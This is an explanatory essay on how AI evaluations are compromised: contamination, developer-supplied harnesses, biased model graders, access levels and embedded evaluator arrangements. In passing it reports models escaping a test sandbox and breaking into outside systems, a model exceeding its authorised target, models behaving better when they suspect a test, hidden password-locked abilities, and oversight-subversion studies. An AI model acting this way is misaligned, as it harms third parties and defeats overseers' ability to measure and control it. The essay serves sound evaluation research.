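Keeping test questions private prevents a developer from training on them, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five kinds in *Benchmark Contamination* and argue that a private test set stops only one. For example, a private genetics test based on published case reports can still reward a model that has read the reports. A question that asks a model to predict a discovery tests memory if the model's training data include the discovery. A new problem can follow such a familiar pattern that the model doesn't need to reason. A model with tools can search for the answer during the test.

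To stop models from looking up the answers, Epoch AI cuts off network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified and deletes the part of each program's history that contains the repair. A capable model may still get past such barriers. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

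A model is less likely to have memorised the answers to questions published after its training data ends. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding tools, lists the date on which each model's training data ended. The latest was January 31, 2026, so one part of the test used only problems from March 2 onwards, to leave a 30-day margin. The researchers couldn't rely on a model's own account of its training, since DeepSeek's model gave three different dates when asked repeatedly. They also checked before each run that the company was serving the right model. New questions don't stay new for long, and writing them is expensive. They may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, which makes progress harder to measure.

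Secret test questions become a less reliable measure of ability if a developer can keep asking for scores, because each score reveals a little about the answers. For example, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 200 sheets of random answers to such a test, with 1,000 true-or-false questions, and learn the exact score of each sheet. She then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote among all the sheets. Her final sheet will score about 64%, but she would still get 50% on new questions.

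In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The developer works with one set of data, and a custodian keeps a second set hidden. When the developer asks how well a version performs, the custodian's software compares the version's results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the software returns the result from the developer's own set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. The software also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out exactly where it lies. After the software has returned a fixed number of hidden results, the custodian needs a new hidden set.

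Adding noise to the scores allows many queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting, meaning that a version does better on the developer's data than on the hidden data. But on a set of 50 problems, the noise would hide small improvements. The mathematics also assumes that the developer learns only the scores, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may see the questions too.

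A simpler approach is to limit the number of tries. Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena allow each developer at most three private variants at a time and publish every score permanently. With three equally good variants, the best would score 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 for 27 variants. A limit on simultaneous tests wouldn't stop a developer from testing three new variants every month, so the requirement to publish every score matters more.

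Many of these defences need a custodian whom developers can't influence. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private organisations that hide all or part of their tests. Epoch was a separate organisation with its own staff, but it gave one developer most of FrontierMath's answers because that developer had paid for them. If a custodian keeps its questions from everyone, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The custodian could let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old questions once it has replaced them.

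## Test software, settings and graders supplied by the developer

An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still depend on the developer for the test harness. The outside firm in the break-in example borrowed the developer's harness and so used every setting the developer had chosen, including any undocumented ones.

The manual for *Inspect*, a test harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides an evaluation into three components. A dataset contains the questions, with answers or marking instructions. Solvers send each question to the model, sometimes with extra instructions, tools or several rounds of dialogue. Scorers mark the result. Inspect also keeps a log of each run.

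### How each part can move a score

Even a multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. GPQA-Diamond has 198 hard science questions with four options each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running it, which differ in their instructions and in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Epoch tried several combinations on OpenAI's gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, chance could explain the difference.

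The software matters far more for tasks that take many steps. To repair a program, a model needs a scaffold, the part of the harness that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the results. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It is fair for a developer to tune a scaffold to its own model, but tuning it to the test questions inflates the score. To prevent this inflation, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting results only for the remaining 20% to 30%.

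Limits on tokens (pieces of words) or computer memory can make a model fail a task it could otherwise complete. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly, and some companies that host the model allow fewer. A model may also fail a task it was about to solve if the harness stops a program the moment it exceeds its memory allowance. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), which summarises a study by Anthropic, reasonable differences in computing resources can shift the scores of AI agents by about 2 points, and extreme ones by up to 6.

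Developers sometimes leave out tasks. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

The number of attempts has a larger effect. A model that solves a task on 20% of its tries has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Both figures are accurate, so a developer can advertise the higher one and use the lower one in a safety report.

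A score also depends on which version of the model is tested and how the evaluator accesses it. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on one benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own API and a standard one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared successive versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, between which the cybersecurity test score listed for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy, and that it was considering returning to the lower score.

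Safety filters can hide a model's abilities. Suppose a model could solve half of a set of hacking tasks, but its filter blocks 40% of the tasks at random. The model will score 30%. That score describes the product while the filter works, but understates what an attacker could do after getting past it. A fair comparison between two models needs the same filter settings for both. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a new test, compared with 0% for Astra. The difference is evidence about the models themselves only if Astra also ran without such safeguards.

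Evaluators need a test's log to find out what produced the score. When Epoch tested models through various hosting companies, some of the companies returned errors or cut-off answers, and test software that counts these as wrong will understate the model's ability. One service never received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at all three reasoning levels. An evaluator who receives only the final score from a developer can't discover such faults.

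### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The developer's own settings sometimes give the more useful result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, uses a plain harness so that every model plays under the same conditions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this harness handicapped the company's models. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, as it does in its own products. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

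In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps private, using its standard harness and an adapter for OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
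| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, changing only the harness makes an 80-point difference. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions. For a test of dangerous abilities, the adapter's results matter more, because users can switch on the same features. An evaluator that followed IEEE's default and brought its own harness could therefore have badly underestimated Astra. But the adapter makes the evaluation less independent, because it passes along reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

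ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that auditors do the same whenever a company wants them to use its tools. Readers can then see from a large gap between the two scores that the harness matters. The gap persists in newer models. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter.

Before publication, OpenAI also changed which of these results it reported. A draft of its launch post gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.99%, close to the score at high effort, and stated that OpenAI's scores were the maximum at any level of effort. Picking the best of six levels raises the score little when all of them are near 100%, but on a noisier test it would favour lucky runs, as picking the best of 27 variants does.

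### The o3 gap

The best-known dispute over settings concerns o3's score on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% in December 2024. Epoch tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch published this result on April 18 (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Chance can't plausibly explain a 15-point gap, because the difference between two scores on tests of this size has a standard error of about 4 points. The two measurements used different models and problem sets, and probably different computing budgets and harnesses.

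The change of model is well established. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release version, called the public o3 "a different model". An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that this version also did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's reasoning tests. These sources do not show how much the change lowered o3's FrontierMath score.

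The set of problems had also changed, from 180 to 290, but this can't account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 successes. Even if the larger set contained all the older problems and all 29 successes were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the original 180.

OpenAI's own announcement suggests that the computing budget was a reason for the gap between its o3 score and Epoch's. Mark Chen, an OpenAI research leader, had said that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing while answering. The announcement also included a lower score, close to what Epoch later measured. Glazer of Epoch noted that OpenAI had published one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Most of the gap therefore existed in December, before OpenAI released a different model and Epoch used a larger set of problems.

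The cause of the higher score remains unknown. Glazer said it could have come from tools, scaffolding, extreme amounts of computing or a majority vote among several answers. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's figure of over 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold.

The 10% score was the better guide for customers, and Glazer doubted that the public could reach 25%. The 25% score was also useful for forecasting risk, because it showed what the technology could do with a larger budget. OpenAI could have avoided much of the confusion by stating the budget, the tools and the number of attempts beside each score.

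Some developers' scores are easier to reproduce. Epoch AI compared leading models' self-reported GPQA scores with its own and found no significant differences. However, GPQA needs little software, and a comparison based on its 198 questions can easily miss a difference of 5 points.

### Language models as graders

Evaluators often have a second language model grade long reports and conversations, because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, giving them a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did. Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher, although the researchers had too little data to establish bias.

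Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the question from models that grade themselves to models that grade similar ones. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often their accuracy alone would make them agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

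Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' free-form answers to questions with known solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One likely reason is that a judge that tends to make a certain mistake will often accept it in another model's answer. A grader from another company doesn't necessarily remove the problem, since capable models from rival companies share many errors.

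A model's preference for its own answers is partly justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. When a strong model answered wrongly, however, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer anyway. Letting the model reason at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

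A biased grader can give different scores to two equally good models. Suppose both answer 60% of the questions correctly, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers from each. It accepts 5% of the first model's wrong answers but 15% of the second's, because the second model resembles the grader. The first model will score 59% and the second 63%.

Evaluators can correct for this if people mark a random sample of the same answers. Let a be the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

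true score = (reported score − b) / (1 − a − b)

For the second model, this gives (0.63 − 0.15) / 0.80, or 60%. The evaluator has to estimate a and b separately for each model, since averaging them across both models would not remove the bias. The human markers also need to be reliable, which is difficult when most experts can't judge the answers.

### Petri and Inspect

Software can move between developers and evaluators, as with the widely used tool Petri. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 to look for behaviour such as deception. An "auditor" model acts out a scenario with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

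In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now describes Petri as a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team, a group that tests models by attacking them.

Inspect went in the other direction, from an evaluator to the industry. UK AISI released it in May 2024 and says leading AI companies have contributed to it. According to OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024), J.J. Allaire led its development while on the institute's staff. He has since founded Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) still lists the institute as the author, while PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists Allaire on both Inspect and add-ons for Petri.

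| | Petri | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | Anthropic, a developer | UK AISI, an evaluator |
| Purpose | Simulated conversations that probe a model's behaviour | General software for running and scoring tests |
| Upkeep in 2026 | Meridian Labs with UK AISI's Red Team | UK AISI, with Meridian Labs' founder also on the package |
| Known outside users | UK AISI | Apollo Research, METR, Epoch AI |

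Anthropic no longer controls Petri's development, but the tool, which comes with more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring categories, is still based on Anthropic's work. The examples in its instructions use one Claude model as auditor and another as judge to test an OpenAI model. An evaluator who kept those settings and tested a Claude model would have Anthropic's models in all three roles, but can avoid this by choosing other models in the settings. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* raises a different objection, that two runs of nominally the same test may not be comparable because the auditor invents a new scenario each time.

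One argument for common tools is that they save evaluators development time. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Common software also makes results easier to compare, and anyone can check open code for mistakes. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect.

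Because Inspect is so popular, many evaluators may share a blind spot. UK AISI, Apollo, METR and Epoch are separate organisations, but an error deep in Inspect could affect all of them, as well as Petri, which now runs on it. The ready-made tests in Inspect Evals are another shared component. A third organisation, the London nonprofit behind Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, maintains them.

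Whether a shared tool is worth the risk of shared errors depends on how good it is. Suppose a common harness causes evaluators to miss a dangerous ability 2% of the time, while two evaluators who write their own harnesses would each miss it 10% of the time, independently. Ignoring other mistakes, the common harness is better for someone who reads only one report, but separate harnesses are better for someone who reads both, because both evaluators would miss the ability only 1% of the time. Evaluators can get much of both benefits by using the common harness for the full test and a different one for a sample of tasks.

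### Writing the tests without running them

Even when the code is open, some participants can have more control over an evaluation than others. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. They also divide design authority between participants who set the framework, including the categories of harm and the automated scorers, and those who only contribute tasks, data or languages to it.

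Adan and colleagues applied these distinctions to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and rated only two as highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a foundation grant for computing, and the SAfriSenti project in South Africa used university hardware and paid cloud services. The language benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench had African-led designs, but their teams depended on outside resources, and Adan and colleagues rated them as partially independent. IrokoBench's team had to combine five short-term sources of computing.

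Hardware was not always the obstacle. A study led from Barcelona analysed fetal ultrasound scans on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, but the hospitals in five African countries that supplied scans did not design the evaluation or carry out the analysis. Adan and colleagues caution that their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, which partly guarantees a link between independence and control of resources. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result.

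Joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes divided the work similarly. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of ten members in three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and in each one the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but a lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Canada, a high-income country, also has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, so national income doesn't fully explain which members ran them.

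Automated judging in that exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scorer. The records can't establish that this arrangement caused the errors, but they do show that a report can list many institutes and still depend on one harness and one set of graders.

### How to qualify a shared harness

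An evaluator can check whether a borrowed test harness works by running tasks whose correct scores are known. A script known to break in should pass, and one that does nothing should fail. A script that needs five hours to break in would reveal a four-hour time limit. Another could alter the score file without breaking in, to check whether cheating earns a pass. To check a model that grades answers, the evaluator can give it answers that experts have already marked, including fluent wrong ones.

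An evaluator can test how well their checks work by having a colleague secretly plant faults, such as removing a tool, shortening a time limit or reversing some grades. Suppose the evaluator finds eight of ten planted faults and four real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about five real faults in total, so about one has not been found. This estimate is probably too low, because real faults are often subtler.

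Evaluators can also hide an ability in a model to test whether a harness reveals it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They could often recover the hidden ability without the password by training the model on a few good answers. A harness that only sends prompts might miss such an ability.

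Independent reruns can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant. If a fault affects a share f of the tasks, a random sample of n tasks will include at least one affected task with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the fault affects 5% of tasks, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected task.

| Share of tasks affected | Reruns for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
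| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An evaluator can rerun an affected task without noticing the fault, because the same harness will usually repeat it. To detect it, the evaluator needs different software or a careful reading of the logs. If each affected task reveals the fault half the time, 60 reruns have a 78% chance of catching it, and the evaluator needs 119 for a 95% chance.

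A model's results also vary from run to run. A model that solves a task half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of runs, even if both harnesses work perfectly. The evaluator can separate this variation from a software fault by feeding the same recorded actions through both harnesses and comparing the scores.

Comparing results with the developer's published scores can reveal gross errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing this on a small exploratory set and suggests using two to five questions. That is too few to reveal much, because a model with a true score of 80% will get three or fewer of five questions right 26% of the time. With a larger set, the risk is that an evaluator will keep adjusting its settings until it matches the developer's score, and so reproduce any error in that score.

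A harness that passes these checks can fail them after an update. Inspect is widely used, but its September 2026 release was still labelled "Beta", and new versions appear often. This weakens the case for treating it as an off-the-shelf tool that needs no qualification under IEEE's rule. Evaluators can record the exact version used for each result and repeat the known-answer tasks whenever the version changes.

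## Developer control over access and publication

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but if a developer keeps a model on its own servers, even an evaluator with its own questions and a well-tested harness needs the developer's permission to test it. The developer also holds the records of how it trained the model and how its staff use it.

### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) breaks access down into the model, information about it, and time, and describes three levels, AL1 to AL3. The table adds the released product, which anyone can use, and employee-like access.

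| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | The model with its safety filters and usage limits | What the model can do without its filters, or any danger before release |
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and minimal information | Whether the model behaves well only because it suspects a test |
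| AL2 (grey-box) | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and substantial information | Whether further training would bring out hidden abilities |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full internal data, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information | Whether staff follow the company's safety rules in their daily work |
| Employee-like | Internal tools, documents and conversations with staff | Anything the developer keeps from that team |

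A refusal from the released product is ambiguous because the model may be unable to do the task or a filter may have blocked it. A developer can resolve this at AL1 by giving the evaluator a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse. Rare behaviour is still hard to find. If a model would agree to sabotage a program once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it agree. At AL2, the evaluator could read the probability of a short reply such as "yes" from the model's internal numbers. This works less well for sabotage that unfolds over hundreds of steps, since no single reply reveals it.

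White-box access lets evaluators train the model further, which is how Greenblatt and colleagues recovered the abilities that they had locked behind a password.

Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments in Charnock and colleagues' scheme take more than 20 business days. In a few days, an evaluator can run ready-made tests but has little time to design and debug new ones, which makes it more tempting to borrow the developer's harness.

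Some models can tell that they are taking a test and behave better because of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it might be under evaluation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, so they would have recorded 13.2% without knowing the rate could nearly double.

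A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so reading its reasoning is not enough either. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. The 6.5% figure is less certain than a count of written remarks because the tools used to read a model's internal data can misinterpret it.

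Apollo proposes "access parity", under which outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators unless the company could show that the outside evaluators didn't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the o3 experiment, which came from a joint project with OpenAI, supports the argument for it.

Some dangers arise too early for tests of the finished model to catch, even with white-box access. Developers often use models internally long before release, when a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer doesn't want) could already do harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.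 The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company monitors all uses of the model, and an evaluator can check these only by examining the company.

Wider access is risky for developers because evaluators could leak trade secrets, misuse a model that has no safeguards, or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes that neither exposed sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the visit. The risks justify controlling how evaluators handle secrets, but not what they conclude.

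### From one visitor to embedded teams

In METR's first embedded pilot, in early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full 26-page report on the pilot, while only some of METR's own staff received a copy, which was redacted.

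METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed each of four companies as a whole instead of a single model. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

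Evaluators with good access to a model aren't always free to publish. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, as METR stated at the top. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to providing it. He described this as the key step for verifying any promise to slow AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12.

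Under terms it announced on October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

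OpenAI began with a smaller, three-week project, published on October 22, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks.

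The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and the work is at least closer to helping OpenAI improve its models than to validating them for the public.

These agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees matters because they tell evaluators what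 the evaluators have missed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. But the restrictions may already limit the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding.

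### Who decides what

The arrangements differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Arrangement | Scope | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies, using the models and information they supplied | Companies approved the release of non-public information | One assessment, which METR hopes to repeat periodically |
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | Ongoing |
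| METR at OpenAI | METR sets its priorities within one training run and agreed limits | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | First of two planned assessments |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed questions about subversion | As above, with extra limits on what employees tell Apollo | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models | As above, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Six weeks |

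Anthropic's categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The latter is much broader than Anthropic's categories, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

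Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Apollo can publish what staff tell it in conversation, such as an engineer's statement that her team skipped a planned safety test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

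The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may keep the most useful part of Transluce's work from the public, if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the complete report, including these results, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation's board, so the final appeal stays within OpenAI's governance.

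None of the evaluators can force a developer to continue. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce could soften its first report in the hope of securing the second assessment, but it has made private pressure harder by promising to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

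### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The most informative test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing research. If AI systems can speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

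Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data with its models.

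Anthropic shared information that METR could not have obtained through an API. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes the compute used for each kind of training, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

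The main published evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR chose its own analysis but relied on a capability index that belonged to Anthropic, the company under assessment. An error in the scores around October 2025 would distort the growth rates both before and after that date. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year over the 19 months before October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic had scored its October 2025 model 3 points too low, the corrected growth would be about 12 points a year before that date and 16 afterwards, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3.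 Outside analysts using the same scores would get the wrong ratio even if they were honest.

There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR deserves credit for publishing a result that weakened its headline estimate, but readers still don't know which explanation is right.

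### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. It said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing secrets.

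It is hard to tell from the published evidence how much METR learned from its access. According to Mowshowitz, the recent scores of internal models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty. Most of the benefit of this access therefore seems to lie in the redacted material, which includes an analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further progress. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a greater loss, because other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

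In November, METR told readers that most of what had persuaded it was missing. Earlier redactions had mattered less. After the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Sato listed what had been redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. The Frontier Risk Report in May also left out non-public information that the companies had not approved for release.

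Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. An account of which methods speed up AI research would help competitors adopt them, which could increase the danger METR was studying. But the same rule allows a company to remove information that merely embarrasses it, and outsiders can't easily tell why something was removed.

Suppose a report contains 100 pieces of evidence, 20 of them embarrassing to the developer. One developer redacts 30% of the evidence purely to protect trade secrets, so each redaction has a 20% chance of hiding something embarrassing. Another redacts all 20 embarrassing pieces and 30% of the other 80, which makes 44 redactions, each with a 45% chance of hiding something embarrassing. Readers who see only the gaps don't know which kind of developer redacted the report, but the evaluator does, so the evaluator's right to say whether the redactions were justified is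 valuable.

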